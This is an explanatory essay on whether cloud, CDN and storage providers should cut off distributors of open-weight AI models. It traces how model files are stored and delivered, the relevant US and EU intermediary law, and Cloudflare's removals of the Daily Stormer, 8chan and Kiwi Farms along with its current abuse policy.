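# Whether cloud, CDN and storage providers should cut off distributors of AI models

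## How model files reach users, and what neutrality means for each provider

A trained AI model consists mostly of learned numbers, called weights, which its makers save in one or more large files. Anyone with these files and a powerful enough computer can run the model. Some developers keep their weights private, while others release open-weight models, which anyone may download. People usually download them from a model hub, a website such as Hugging Face or Civitai where users upload models. The hubs rent much of their computing and networking from infrastructure providers, companies that store files, deliver content, block attacks or run computations for sites they don't operate. Two of the best known are Cloudflare and Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business.

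An infrastructure provider can end its contract with a model hub, and people who object to a model may press it to do so. Providers faced the same demand years before open-weight AI, over a neo-Nazi website and over leaked diplomatic cables. The effect of withdrawing depends a good deal on which service the provider supplied. People call several of these services "hosting", so this section distinguishes them by following one model from the developer to a user's disk.

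### From upload to disk

Hugging Face (2024) used Meta's language model Llama 3 70B as an example in an account of its own storage. The model's weights come to 131 GB, in 30 files. Uploads to the hub went into Amazon S3, an object storage service (rented storage that holds files of any kind), in an AWS region in northern Virginia. That is the lasting copy, and the company whose machines hold it is the origin host. The model's repository on the hub is separate and much smaller. According to Hugging Face's *Xet* documentation, it contains pointer files, while the weights are in the remote storage.

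A user who wants the model starts with a name, huggingface.co. The hub holds that name through a domain registrar, a company that enters names in the internet's registries, and the domain name system (DNS) translates it into a machine's numerical address. Neither the registrar nor the DNS operator handles any weights. If either drops the hub, the name stops working and every link to its models breaks, though the files are intact. Switching to another DNS operator takes hours, and moving the name to a new registrar usually takes days. An owner who loses the name altogether has to find a new one and tell everyone.

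Many sites put a reverse proxy in front of their own machines. This is a network that receives all the traffic first, passes on ordinary requests and absorbs DDoS attacks, in which an attacker floods a site with traffic from many machines to knock it offline. DNS then returns the proxy's address instead of the site's, which is why Cloudflare receives complaints about files it does not store. Cloudflare's *Our approach to abuse* points out that the company's address appears in the public records of the millions of sites it protects.

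Hugging Face's *Download Protocol* describes a two-stage transfer in which the user's program requests instructions for putting the file together, then fetches the data. For files over a few megabytes, the link leads to CloudFront rather than huggingface.co, according to a comment in Hugging Face's *Source code for huggingface_hub.file_download*. CloudFront is AWS's content delivery network (CDN), a network of servers that keeps temporary copies of a site's files near its visitors. When someone in an area first requests a file, the CDN fetches it from the origin host and keeps a copy for later requests. In *Xet-backed storage benchmarks*, a 100 MB file took 1.54 seconds the first time and between 0.51 and 1.31 seconds on the next three tries.

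Once all the files have downloaded, the user has a complete model that no upstream provider can take back. Running a model with 131 GB of weights takes more memory than most personal computers have, so many people rent machines for inference (running a model to produce outputs). They can rent directly from a cloud company or use a service such as Inference Endpoints, which Hugging Face's *Building for an Open Future* presents as the easiest way to deploy a model.

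Amazon handled both storage and delivery for this one download, and it also sells DNS, DDoS protection and computing. A hub can therefore depend on far fewer companies than layers, and if one company closes the hub's account, the hub can lose several layers at once.

### Three jobs called hosting

The file's survival depends most on the origin host, which keeps the lasting copy. If the host stops storing the file, the CDN's copies expire over the following hours or days, and then nobody can download it from that address. This is a small obstacle for a single model, since somebody has the weights on disk and can upload them to another storage company the same day.

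A whole hub is much harder to move. The closest thing to a test is the change of storage system described in Hugging Face's *Migrating the Hub from Git LFS to Xet* (2025). In six months the company moved 500,000 repositories holding 20 petabytes, or 20 million gigabytes. At the peak rate it reported, about 300 gigabits a second, copying that much data nonstop would take roughly six days, so bandwidth explains little of the six months. The engineers were also dealing with full disks and overloaded servers, and they had promised themselves not to interrupt anyone's downloads. Even so, this was an easy move, because the old store stayed readable throughout and the files ended up on S3 again. A hub that loses its account without warning has neither advantage unless it has been paying for a second full copy somewhere else. The storage format should not tie a hub to its provider, since IETF's *XET*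 (2025), a draft specification from the internet's main standards body, describes the protocol as provider-agnostic. The main obstacles are the volume of data and the egress fee, which many storage companies charge for each gigabyte that leaves.

A CDN has a smaller role than the origin host because it passes on only temporary copies. If it withdraws, users can still download the permanent copy from the origin host, though more slowly and at greater cost. The extra cost is not trivial, since a thousand downloads of Llama 3 70B transfer 131 terabytes, about as much as all Hugging Face users uploaded on 11 October 2024. The distributor can switch to another CDN by signing a contract and changing a DNS record, but it has somewhat fewer to choose from because most CDNs set limits suited to ordinary web content (CloudFront's was 50 GB per file).

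DDoS protection often comes in the same package as the CDN, and losing it can be far worse than losing the CDN. A site that loses its protection while under attack goes offline until it finds another network big enough to absorb the traffic. Cloudflare's *Unpacking the Stack and Addressing Complaints about Content* (2019) says that "a handful" of companies have networks large enough to keep contested content online. Cloudflare sells this protection and was arguing for its own neutrality, so it had an interest in making that claim, but the point about scale is plausible.

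The distinction between lasting and temporary copies has also become less clear. Hugging Face's *Introducing Buckets* (2026) describes the object storage that the hub launched in March 2026, which includes an option called pre-warming. The customer names a cloud region, and Hugging Face puts the data there before any job requests it. Common Crawl, a non-profit that archives the web, keeps pre-warmed copies in two Google Cloud regions and one AWS region. Hugging Face and Google have also been building a gateway that caches the hub's models inside Google Cloud. These copies are called caches, but because someone chooses their location in advance, they look more like storage than copies created by a visitor's request do.

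The third job is running the model. A provider that withdraws this service immediately stops the outputs for everyone who relied on it, but the weights stay available to anyone with other hardware. *Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2024) describes how, in 2022, the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher trained a language model on more than 130 million posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board and uploaded it to Hugging Face as GPT-4chan. Visitors could download it or try it in a "playground" on the site. The company's chief executive, Clément Delangue, at first offered to leave the download up if Kilcher added warnings and switched off the playground and the one-click deployment, which would have limited the model to people with some technical skill. The staff later blocked access entirely.

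A customer who loses a computing provider can copy the weights to another fairly quickly if the new provider has enough suitable chips available and accepts the customer. The loss hurts a hub that depends on selling image generation much more than one that mainly offers free downloads.

### What "neutral" can mean

Content neutrality is a provider's policy of serving lawful customers regardless of what they publish. The term covers several positions that lead to different decisions in the same case.

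The broadest form of neutrality is to serve everything lawful. Cloudflare argued in 2019 that basic internet services are like electricity, the telephone or parcel delivery, which people expect to have however they plan to use them. The provider still has to decide what is lawful, which is hard when no court has considered the weight file in question.

A stricter version is to act only on legal orders, which takes the decision away from the company. Cloudflare argued in the same essay that due process for infrastructure has to mean "rules set and adjudicated by external decision-makers", because lawmakers have a political legitimacy that companies lack. But legal orders take time, and users can copy a model thousands of times before a judge reviews the case.

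Other providers decide who should act by how close each service is to the content, and Cloudflare divides up its own products the same way. On this view, the hub should act first because it can remove one model and leave the rest. The origin host should act next, and the CDN, the DDoS shield and the registrar should act last or never, since they can only cut off the whole site. A company can therefore be strict about what it stores while staying neutral about what its network carries.

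The remaining position is the opposite of neutrality: the provider lists what customers may not do or store in its acceptable-use policy and enforces those standards on every product at every layer. Cloudflare accepted this practice for search engines and social networks, reasoning that unhappy users can go elsewhere, but objected to it for infrastructure because customers often cannot. The objection therefore depends on how hard the service is to replace. It is strongest for DDoS protection and for the storage under a very large hub, and fairly weak for a company that stores one customer's copy of one model.

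### Conduit, caching and hosting in law

Two laws have shaped these positions by classifying intermediaries by what they do with other people's data. In the United States, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 (DMCA) set rules for intermediaries that cover only copyright, now in section 512 of the U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights*. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) covers all kinds of illegal content (Council of the European Union, 2022). Both laws protect providers from liability for what their customers send or store, with stricter conditions for storage than for transmission. The table classifies services using the DSA's own examples, and *Other intermediary services*, from Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, classifies CDNs and cloud providers the same way.

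| Category | Typical services | What triggers a need to act under the DMCA | What triggers a need to act under the DSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conduit | Internet access, DNS, registrars | No notice does | No notice does; a court or authority may still order action |
| Caching | CDNs, reverse proxies | A notice, but only once the originating site has removed the material or a court has ordered its removal there | Knowledge that the source has removed the material, or that a court or authority has ordered removal |
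| Hosting | Object storage, web hosting, cloud computing | Knowledge of infringement, facts that make it apparent, or a valid notice | Knowledge of illegal content, which a sufficiently precise notice can supply |

A valid DMCA notice must identify the work and the infringing material, give enough information to locate the material, and include a signature and a statement of good faith. The sender must also swear, under penalty of perjury, to be acting for the owner of the right. The host then promptly removes the file and tells the customer. If the customer sends a counter-notice, the host restores the file after 10 to 14 business days unless the complainant has gone to court. This process applies to individual files, but customers can also lose their accounts, because providers must have a policy of terminating repeat infringers "in appropriate circumstances". That condition also applies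 to conduits and caches. A hub is an account holder at its storage company, so repeated notices about its users' uploads could in principle count against the hub.

These are conditions of a defence, so a provider that ignores them has not thereby broken the law. This distinction matters more since the Supreme Court's March 2026 decision in *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*. Record companies had won $1 billion from Cox, an internet access provider that kept serving subscribers after repeated notices of illegal downloading. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains that the Court threw out the verdict. Knowing that some customers will infringe is no longer enough for contributory liability; the provider must have induced the infringement or tailored its service to it. Justice Sotomayor,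 who agreed with the result but not the reasoning, warned that access providers now have little reason to keep meeting the DMCA's conditions. Vicarious liability, a separate doctrine, still applies to those who profit directly from infringement they could stop.

In Europe a notice gives a host knowledge of illegal content only if a diligent provider could see the illegality "without a detailed legal examination". General awareness that some customers store illegal things does not count, and the DSA forbids governments from imposing a general duty to monitor. This test is harder to apply to a weight file than to a photograph that is illegal on its face, because the file is a mass of numbers and the complaint is usually about what somebody could make with it. Gorwa and Veale describe models as tools as well as content, and found in early 2024 that model hubs fell between the EU's platform rules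 and its AI rules. The DSA defines illegal content as information that breaks the law "in itself or in relation to an activity". That might cover a model built for an illegal purpose, but a storage company could seldom tell whether it did from a notice without some legal work.

The legal meaning of "hosting" is also much wider than the everyday one. It covers the hub, the storage company beneath it and the company that rents out computing. Under the DSA's recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before its articles), cloud services that serve as infrastructure for a platform do not count as disseminating its content to the public. The recitals also provide that requests to act against a specific item should as a rule go to the provider that can do so, which for a single model on a hub will normally be the hub. A host that suspends or closes an account over content must give the customer a statement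 of reasons, even when it acts on a breach of its own terms. The DSA's article on this duty does not extend to a CDN that only caches.

American providers look to Section 230, a 1996 provision titled *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*, for protection against most claims outside copyright. It bars courts from treating a provider as the publisher of information that somebody else supplied, even after the provider receives notice about it. It also shields good-faith removal of material that the provider finds objectionable, whether or not the Constitution protects that material. A storage company is therefore protected whether it keeps a controversial hub or removes the hub's files. Section 230 does not protect against federal criminal prosecution, including over child sexual abuse images, or against intellectual property claims and certain sex-trafficking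 claims. It also does not protect anyone who is responsible "in whole or in part" for creating the information. A company that only stores weights looks safe on that point. A company that runs the model and returns its outputs has a weaker case, and the statute's text does not settle it.

That protection has become less secure. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled that Section 230 is a defence against liability and gives no immunity from being sued. Mike Masnick objects in Techdirt's *section 230* stories that the law was valuable mainly because it got bad cases dismissed early, before legal bills mounted. In December 2025 Senator Dick Durbin's office announced a Senate bill that would repeal the section two years after enactment (*Durbin, Graham Introduce Bill To Sunset Section 230 Immunity For Tech Companies*).

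## Cloudflare's removal of the Daily Stormer, 8chan and Kiwi Farms

American law leaves infrastructure providers largely free to choose whether to drop a customer over what it publishes. Cloudflare dropped the neo-Nazi blog Daily Stormer in August 2017, the anonymous message board 8chan in August 2019 and the harassment forum Kiwi Farms in September 2022, all without a court order to do so. It protected the sites against DDoS attacks, while other companies stored their files. Although none of the three distributed AI models, their removals are the fullest record of how a provider that calls itself neutral decides to drop a customer, because Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, published his reasons each time and researchers later measured what happened to the sites.

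### August 2017: the Daily Stormer

The Daily Stormer, a neo-Nazi site that Andrew Anglin started in 2013, helped organise the "Unite the Right" rally in Charlottesville, Virginia, where a driver killed a counter-protester, Heather Heyer, on 12 August 2017. The site then ran a story mocking her. Its registrar, GoDaddy, gave it 24 hours to move its domain name, and the site turned to Google, which also cancelled the registration, according to Fortune's *Google, GoDaddy Dump Web Domain of Neo-Nazi Site Daily Stormer* (2017). A third registrar, Tucows, also refused the name, according to *Bad Gateway*, a study by the extremism researcher Megan Squire for the Anti-Defamation League.

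Cloudflare had kept serving the Daily Stormer. Its position went back to at least 2013, when it answered questions about another customer by saying that removal would only make a site slower and easier to attack, and that investigating the speech on its network would be "creepy". On 16 August, Cloudflare stopped carrying the Daily Stormer's traffic, stopped answering DNS requests for its domain names and barred it from signing up again. In *Why We Terminated Daily Stormer*, Prince wrote that the tipping point was a claim by the people behind the site that Cloudflare secretly supported their ideology.

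Cloudflare's CEO, Matthew Prince, was blunter in an email to staff, which appears in Gizmodo's *Cloudflare CEO on Terminating Service to Neo-Nazi Site*. He called the decision to drop the Daily Stormer "arbitrary" and said it was different from what he had told senior colleagues the day before. He wrote that he had woken up in a bad mood and decided to throw the site off the internet, and that nobody should have that power.

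Activists had been demanding that Cloudflare drop the Daily Stormer, but the first requests came from hackers who wanted its protection removed so that they could attack the site. Attackers knocked the site offline as soon as the protection ended, according to Business Insider's *Cloudflare CEO*. Prince considered this a serious objection to his decision, since dropping the site let vigilantes decide what stays online. Cloudflare's transparency reports had also stated since 2013 that the company had never dropped a customer or taken down content because of political pressure, and he expected a long internal debate about whether that statement could stay.

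SiliconANGLE (2017) reported that a Russian web host and another registrar, Namecheap, dropped the site before the end of the week. The site got free protection against attacks from BitMitigate, a months-old company whose founder, Nick Lim, was 20. Lim says in ProPublica's *Spurned by Major Companies, The Daily Stormer Returns to the Web* that he believed in free speech and also wanted publicity for his business. The site replaced Cloudflare within two days but had much more trouble keeping a domain name.

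### August 2019: 8chan

8chan was an imageboard, a site where anonymous users post pictures and text. Gunmen in Christchurch, New Zealand, in Poway, California, and in El Paso, Texas, posted manifestos there before their attacks in 2019. Seventy-five people died in the three shootings, by the count that Ruddock and Glaser (2022) give in *Is A Tech Company Ever Neutral?*

After the El Paso shooting, Cloudflare reversed its position on 8chan within a day of sustained pressure. Kevin Roose of the New York Times spoke to Prince twice that Sunday, in a report reprinted by the NZ Herald. Early in the afternoon, Prince was torn, saying that a ban would make things easier for Cloudflare but make it harder for the police to watch hate groups. The company's general counsel, Douglas Kramer, meanwhile told news outlets that 8chan would stay because Cloudflare was "largely a neutral utility service".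 A few hours later, Prince called Roose back to say that Cloudflare would drop 8chan, and service stopped at midnight Pacific time.

In *Terminating Service for 8Chan*, Prince drew the line at platforms that directly inspire tragic events and are "lawless by design". He conceded that 8chan might not have broken the letter of the law by refusing to moderate. He was clearer about what he meant by "lawless" in the interview with Roose, where he said that 8chan ignored complaints and sometimes turned them against the people who made them, which in his view set it apart from Facebook.

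ITPro's *For Cloudflare, is hate speech too profitable to give up?* argues that these positions contradict each other, because if extreme sites should stay on the network so that the police can monitor them, 8chan should too. ITPro attributes both the 2017 and 2019 removals to public pressure. Prince came close to agreeing when he wrote that dropping 8chan "takes heat off of us" but does nothing about why people commit mass shootings.

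The other providers decided quickly. 8chan's domain moved from Tucows to Epik, a registrar that publicly favours free speech. Squire writes that Tucows cancelled the registration, but a Tucows manager said that 8chan transferred the name itself while the company was still talking to law enforcement, according to WHYY's *'Uniquely lawless'*. Epik had bought BitMitigate, the service that had rescued the Daily Stormer, so 8chan came back behind it on Monday morning.

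8chan's return through BitMitigate lasted a few hours. BitMitigate rented servers from Voxility, which took 8chan offline again by ending its dealings with BitMitigate and Epik over the site, as TheWrap's *8Chan Still Offline After Losing Another Host* describes. The next day Epik announced that BitMitigate would not support 8chan after all, according to The Columbian's *Epik reverses course, says BitMitigate will not support 8chan*. The board returned in November under the name 8kun.

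Epik's reliance on Voxility is the closest parallel to a model hub's position. A hub that rents its servers also relies on an upstream company that can cut off the whole business because of one user.

### September 2022: Kiwi Farms

Kiwi Farms is a forum whose members pick targets, many of them transgender or disabled, and harass them online and off. *No Easy Way Out* (Vu, Hutchings and Anderson, 2023) describes it as the largest and longest-running forum of its kind. By 2022 it had lost its advertising, its payment processors, hundreds of rented servers and the licence for its forum software. In 2021 the registrar DreamHost dropped it after a software developer whom its users had harassed killed himself. DreamHost gave it 14 days to find a new registrar, and the forum stayed online. Vu and colleagues found no effect from any of these losses on the forum's overall activity.

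On 5 August 2022 a Kiwi Farms member sent a false report to the police in London, Ontario, claiming that the transgender activist Clara Sorrenti had committed murders and was planning more. Armed officers came to her home. Making such a false report is a form of harassment known as swatting. Forum members then tracked and threatened her and her family. On 22 August she started a Twitter campaign, #dropkiwifarms, which aimed mainly at Cloudflare and included plans for a protest at its headquarters.

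Cloudflare first responded on Wednesday 31 August, without mentioning Kiwi Farms. In *Cloudflare's abuse policies & approach*, Prince and Alissa Starzak, then the company's head of public policy, set out separate rules for each type of product and ruled out ending protection against attacks because of what a customer publishes. They compared doing so to a fire department letting the houses of bad people burn. They added that dropping two sites in the past did not mean Cloudflare had been right to do so or would do so again.

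Cloudflare blocked Kiwi Farms three days after publishing its abuse policy. Prince wrote in *Blocking Kiwifarms* that targeted threats on the forum had escalated over 48 hours into an "unprecedented emergency and immediate threat to human life". He said Cloudflare had reported posts to the police in several jurisdictions, but the danger was growing faster than they could investigate. He denied that the pressure campaign was the direct reason for the block, repeated that the policy still stood and cautioned against treating the block as a precedent. He also expected the forum to find other providers, and worried that the block might make its users more dangerous.

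Other companies followed over the next two months. DDoS-Guard, a Russian competitor of Cloudflare's, took over protecting the forum but withdrew on 5 September. DiamWall then did the same and withdrew on 15 September. Both firms dropped the forum after saying that moderating customers' sites was not their job. In late October the campaign reached the Tier-1 networks, the roughly 15 backbone carriers that connect the rest of the internet. Lumen, Arelion, GTT and Zayo at times refused to carry traffic to the forum.

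One company, the Greek authority Harica, which issues security certificates, put off cutting ties with the forum. In May 2023 it announced that it would revoke the certificates for the forum's dark-web address, which only special browser software can reach. It then received a polite message explaining that only two authorities in the world issued certificates of that type, and it postponed the decision because the forum had so few alternatives. Prince had a similar worry in 2017, that contested sites depend on a few giant networks, but he dropped the Daily Stormer anyway.

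### Whether the three reasons make one rule

Prince has said repeatedly that rules for content should be public and consistent. Applying each of his reasons to all three sites is one way to check his own decisions against that standard.

| Reason Prince gave | Daily Stormer | 8chan | Kiwi Farms |
|---|---|---|---|
| The site claims Cloudflare as an ally (2017) | Yes | Prince did not allege it | Prince did not allege it |
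| Lawless by design, with deaths as a result (2019) | Prince said so two years later | Yes | Doubtful: people killed themselves after harassment, but the owner condemned swatting |
| Emergency threat to life, with the police too slow (2022) | No, by Prince's later account | No, by Prince's later account | Yes |

The first reason is unrelated to harm. A rule based on it would let customers publish anything that didn't mention Cloudflare. The company's behaviour over the following weeks fits such a rule better than a ban on neo-Nazi sites, because in late September it was still serving Iron March, a neo-Nazi recruitment forum, according to The Stranger's *This Web Service Banned the Daily Stormer* (2017).

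By 2019 Cloudflare's test for removing a site was based on harm and how the owners ran the site. Prince applied it retroactively to the Daily Stormer, calling both it and 8chan "lawless platforms" that their makers had designed to be unmoderated. This describes 8chan much better than the Daily Stormer, which it describes poorly because the site was a blog whose owner chose what went on it.

Cloudflare's 2022 reason replaced its earlier ones, which Prince disowned by writing that the company should have waited for legal process with both the Daily Stormer and 8chan. He described the threats on Kiwi Farms as specific and targeted. Someone could argue that 8chan also met the emergency test, because three gunmen had used it within five months and a fourth was a real possibility, but nobody could have named the fourth gunman's victims in advance.

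The three removals follow no single rule, but the reason given for removing Kiwi Farms could serve as one. A provider would act when someone faces a specific threat to life, the police know about it and waiting for them is likely to be too slow. Outsiders would still have trouble checking such a decision. Prince did not quote or describe the threats, so readers have to take his word that there was an emergency. A file of model weights would seldom meet this test, because it poses no threat to a particular person.

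The removals all involved publicity. Squire studied four extremist sites and found that infrastructure companies considered acting only after violent or highly publicised events. Prince's denial about Kiwi Farms is also narrower than it first looks. By his own account, the campaign angered the forum's users, who then posted worse threats, and those threats led to the block. Without the campaign, there may have been no emergency to respond to. The threats were still real, and Sorrenti had good reason to campaign, but the campaign's role means that a customer could not have predicted Cloudflare's decision from its policy, published three days earlier.

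### What removal did to the sites

Prince wrote in 2019 that the Daily Stormer was still available and bragging of more readers than ever. Squire tested claims like this with two public rankings of the million most popular websites. Alexa based its ranking mostly on data from people who had installed a browser extension, and Cisco Umbrella used counts of DNS requests. Neither ranking measures visits directly, and a site's rank could also change if search engines began treating the site differently.

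The rankings differ on the Daily Stormer's first two years. In Umbrella's data, the site had fallen to a quarter or less of its former level by late November 2017, while in Alexa's, two of its replacement addresses did nearly as well as the original. Both show it struggling after it moved to a new address in February 2020. By late 2022 it had changed its domain at least 16 times, and the Southern Poverty Law Center's *Daily Stormer Website Goes Dark Amid Chaos* (2019) describes intermittent outages even with BitMitigate's help. Cloudflare seems to have caused very little of this. The site replaced Cloudflare in two days and then lost one domain after another, so the registrars probably caused most of the decline.

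8chan was disrupted more severely. It ranked 886th on Alexa in March 2019, just after the Christchurch attack. It was largely dormant from August to November, and as 8kun it often ranked outside the top million. In January 2015, by contrast, a registrar cancelled 8chan's domain over child sexual abuse images but let the owner redirect visitors to a new address, and the site regained its ranking in under a month. Squire concludes that removal works best when it is sudden, repeated and simultaneous across several companies, and she advises providers to limit advance notice. That approach may be effective, but it conflicts with the due process Prince says he wants and would be harsh on a model hub that mostly serves lawful users.

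The evidence on Kiwi Farms is much better because Vu and colleagues had been collecting the forum's public posts for years. They had all 10.1 million, by 59,160 users. They added 525,000 messages from the forum's Telegram channels and 11,076 tweets from the campaign. They also collected 4.6 million posts from a rival site, Lolcow Farm, to see whether users had moved there. They used estimates from the analytics firm Similarweb for visits to the forum's six main addresses between July and December 2022. When they checked these estimates against 19 million traffic records of their own, the two correlated at 0.83.

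They then used Cliff's delta to compare the days before Cloudflare's block on 3 September with the days after. This measure pairs every day before with every day after, and subtracts the share of pairs in which the later day was lower from the share in which it was higher. A result of −1 would mean that every day after the block was lower than every day before it. The result for daily posts was −0.89, so a random day after the block had fewer posts than a random day before it about 19 times out of 20. The result for visits across all the addresses was −0.86. Lolcow Farm showed no significant change, which suggests that few people moved there.

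These figures cover everything that happened after 3 September, so they can't isolate Cloudflare's share. The daily record is more helpful:

- **3 September.** Cloudflare blocks the forum. Posting falls by about 20%, but the forum is still online at a Russian address. Web searches for it rise sevenfold, and visits jump by at least half for a few days.
- **5 September.** DDoS-Guard withdraws, and activity drops steeply.
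- **18 September.** All the forum's addresses are down, including the one on the dark web. Posting stays at zero for about a week while users talk on Telegram.
- **27 September.** The forum returns, 24 days after Cloudflare's block.
- **23 October.** Zayo blocks it, and it goes silent for another week.
- **30 October.** It returns again, 57 days after Cloudflare's block, and is mostly stable for the rest of the year.

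Cloudflare's withdrawal alone reduced Kiwi Farms' posts by a fifth. A series of companies had to act to take the forum offline, and each outage lasted only a week. After the second recovery, posts, threads, active users and visits settled at about half their earlier levels. By then the campaign against the forum had faded, with tweets falling from nearly 900 on the busiest day to almost none within weeks. The forum's owner, meanwhile, kept working on repairs.

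Vu and colleagues also report that 87% of casual users left, compared with about half of the core members, the group that had written 80% of the posts. The 87% figure is a less reliable measure than the halving of daily activity. The two groups include all 57,589 people who had posted since 2013, so somebody who wrote one message in 2014 and never came back counts as having left.

The study's claim that the disruption drew in many newcomers is also weaker than it sounds. It counts 1,571 new usernames in the four months after the block, a few of which belonged to returning members, but its network data show about 1,900 new posters in the seven weeks before the campaign began. Recruitment seems to have slowed, although the newcomers' posts scored two to two and a half times as high for toxicity in their first two weeks.

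The authors say the effort failed if the aim was to close the forum, but may have succeeded if the aim was to hurt it. They had no data on offline harassment, so the study can't show whether the campaign achieved its purpose of making the forum's targets safer.

*Cutting a Hydra's Head* (Yen, 2025) traces the forum's later history through its owner's public messages. In late 2022 the owner rebuilt the system. He moved about seven terabytes of content to new storage and put servers in several countries, with other machines in front to filter incoming traffic. He also tested defences that make each visitor's browser do a small computation before the forum responds, and by March 2023 he had a working system called KiwiFlare. Vu and colleagues record that the forum was still mainly on the dark web from May to July 2023.

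On 18 November 2025 a failure at Cloudflare disrupted X, ChatGPT and many other services for several hours. Kiwi Farms stayed online, as any site not using Cloudflare would have, which confirms only that the forum had replaced the service it lost. Yen argues that removal had pushed a determined and capable owner to build defences that no single company could take away. He adds that most sites could not do this, and that the forum lost traffic and visibility.

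A large model hub probably couldn't do it either. Seven terabytes fits on a handful of disks, but Hugging Face moved 20 petabytes in 2025, nearly 3,000 times as much. Someone who shares a few models could copy the forum's methods more easily, but has less need to. A forum depends on members coming back every day and loses them when it is unreachable for weeks, whereas a person who has downloaded a model doesn't need the site again.

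### The authoritarian requests and the feared slide

The main argument against all three removals was that other customers could be next. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warned in 2017 that dropping the Daily Stormer set a dangerous precedent, as Morris (2017) reported in *Daily Stormer Takedown Is 'Dangerous' for Free Speech, Says Electronic Frontier Foundation*. By the end of November 2017, Cloudflare had received more than 7,000 demands to remove offensive content, from across the political spectrum, according to New America's *Toeing the Line Between Censorship and Content Moderation* (2017). One concerned a cooking blog, and nobody at the company could work out why. In the same piece, Prince said he was generally sceptical of slippery-slope arguments but that this one was real.

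In 2019 Prince imagined a repressive government in the Middle East asking Cloudflare to stop protecting a gay rights group because it was "lawless" under local law. Three years later, he and Starzak wrote that after both the 2017 and 2019 removals, authoritarian governments made far more attempts to have Cloudflare drop human rights organisations, often quoting the company's own justification back to it.

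This would be a real harm, and it is plausible, since a word like "lawless" is easy to use that way. But Prince and Starzak named no government and gave no numbers or examples. They were also defending a policy of not removing sites while a campaign was asking them to remove one. Ruddock and Glaser found it unclear whether any of the requests appear in Cloudflare's transparency reports. They also answered the larger argument, that refusing one bad customer would lead to refusing anyone, including the marginalised groups that 8chan's users attacked. They said this had not happened so far.

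Cloudflare described a rise in requests, while its critics pointed to the lack of a rise in removals. Both can be true if the company refused the requests, and Prince and Starzak did not say that it had granted any. The critics have the better evidence on removals. Cloudflare had millions of customers and received thousands of demands a day, and it ended protection over repugnant content twice in the five years before Kiwi Farms. Reason's *Cloudflare Can Cancel Service to Terrible Websites Like Kiwi Farms* argues that each removal makes the next easier to justify and easier to demand, whatever Prince says about precedent. The record gives this some support, since Cloudflare acted again in 2019 and 2022 after calling the previous removal a dangerous step, but removing three extreme sites is much less than the general purge that people feared.

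Prince and Starzak also mention court cases, many brought by copyright owners, in which Cloudflare argues that it should not have to cut off a site worldwide through its DNS service. They wrote that every voluntary removal weakens that argument because it shows that the company can choose. This claim is easier to believe than the one about unnamed governments, and the weakened argument could matter to a model hub that relies on the same DNS service and faces a copyright claim over its weights.

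Any slide has been towards deeper layers of the network. In 2017 the companies that dropped the Daily Stormer were mostly registrars and hosts, along with Cloudflare. In 2019 a firm that leased servers to the company protecting 8chan cut that company off. By 2022 campaigners were pressing the backbone carriers, which have no relationship with the sites they disconnect and usually give no public explanation. The disconnections at that level were partly reversed. The owner of Kiwi Farms asked members who were customers of those carriers to complain, and in January 2023 he announced that none of the Tier-1 networks was blocking the forum any more.

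## Cloudflare's current rules and the dispute over pass-through services

Cloudflare still uses the policy that Prince and Starzak published in August 2022, three days before the company made an exception for Kiwi Farms. Under that policy, what a customer may publish depends on which Cloudflare product stores or delivers it. Two distributors of the same model can therefore face quite different rules, and moving the file to another company's storage can change which rules apply.

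### Three kinds of product

Prince and Starzak sort Cloudflare's products into hosting, security and core internet services. Hosting products are those where Cloudflare keeps the lasting copy of a file. On these it prohibits child sexual abuse material, infringement of intellectual property, active malware, unlawful drug sales, human trafficking, and anything "otherwise illegal, harmful" or in violation of other people's rights. It also prohibits defamation, but only once a legal process has established it. In 2019 Cloudflare had counted hosting among the basic services that companies should provide regardless of content, so the 2022 policy narrowed its neutrality, at least on paper.

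Cloudflare is far more lenient with its security services, which include DDoS protection and a firewall that filters out malicious requests. It refuses sanctioned people and organisations, and it stops serving content that is illegal in the United States, such as child sexual abuse material or content covered by FOSTA, a 2018 law against online sex trafficking. When a foreign court bans content, Cloudflare generally blocks it only in that country and tries to show visitors a link to the order. Cloudflare's abuse page groups its security services with its CDN as "pass-through" services, because another company's machines hold the lasting copy.

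The core services are mainly DNS and WARP, an app that sends a person's internet traffic through Cloudflare's network. Cloudflare usually challenges or appeals legal orders against these services because, according to Prince and Starzak, it can't easily confine such a restriction to one country, so the strictest country's law would apply everywhere.

| Kind of product | Examples | When Cloudflare acts | Position of a model distributor |
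|---|---|---|---|
| Hosting | R2 storage, Pages, Stream | When it judges the content illegal or harmful | Can lose one weight file or the whole account |
| Pass-through | CDN, DDoS protection | For content illegal in the US, sanctions or a legal order | Keeps the service whatever its models can do, unless one of these applies |
| Core | DNS, WARP | On a legal order, usually after contesting it | Very unlikely to lose the service |

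Cloudflare lost one of these disputes on 15 July 2026, when France's highest administrative court, the Council of State, dismissed its challenge to an order from the French media regulator, Arcom. The order requires Cloudflare to block EU-sanctioned Russian outlets for people in France who use its DNS service. EU DisinfoLab (2026), which researches disinformation, considers the ruling important because it lets authorities use open-ended orders to make infrastructure companies comply with EU sanctions. The order covers only France, so Arcom evidently thinks Cloudflare can restrict DNS by country.

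Five weeks before the ruling, Cloudflare (2026) could still state that it had never changed the intended destination of a DNS response at a third party's request. That statement arguably doesn't cover refusing to answer a request, since a refusal doesn't change where the request leads. A model hub has little reason to worry about the French precedent unless its operator is under EU sanctions.

### The telephone company and the fire brigade

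Prince and Starzak defend the lenient rule for security services by comparing them to a fire brigade, which saves bad people's houses too, and to a telephone company, which doesn't end a customer's contract because the customer says racist things on the line. They add that more than a fifth of the web used Cloudflare's security services in 2022, so any standard the company adopted would affect a great many people.

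The fire comparison is better because people who launch DDoS attacks are usually breaking the law, and Prince's 2017 worry about letting vigilantes get their way still applies.

The telephone comparison is weaker. American telephone companies have a legal duty to carry everyone's calls, whereas Cloudflare chose to be neutral and has made three exceptions. A CDN also stores copies of files and generally sends them to anyone who asks, while a telephone company doesn't normally record calls and play them to others.

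Neither comparison is much of an argument for providing CDN service. Faster downloads don't protect anyone from a crime, so Cloudflare could in principle keep shielding a site from attack while refusing to cache its files. That would make little difference to a forum, because its pages are small, but it could leave a model distributor with large egress fees.

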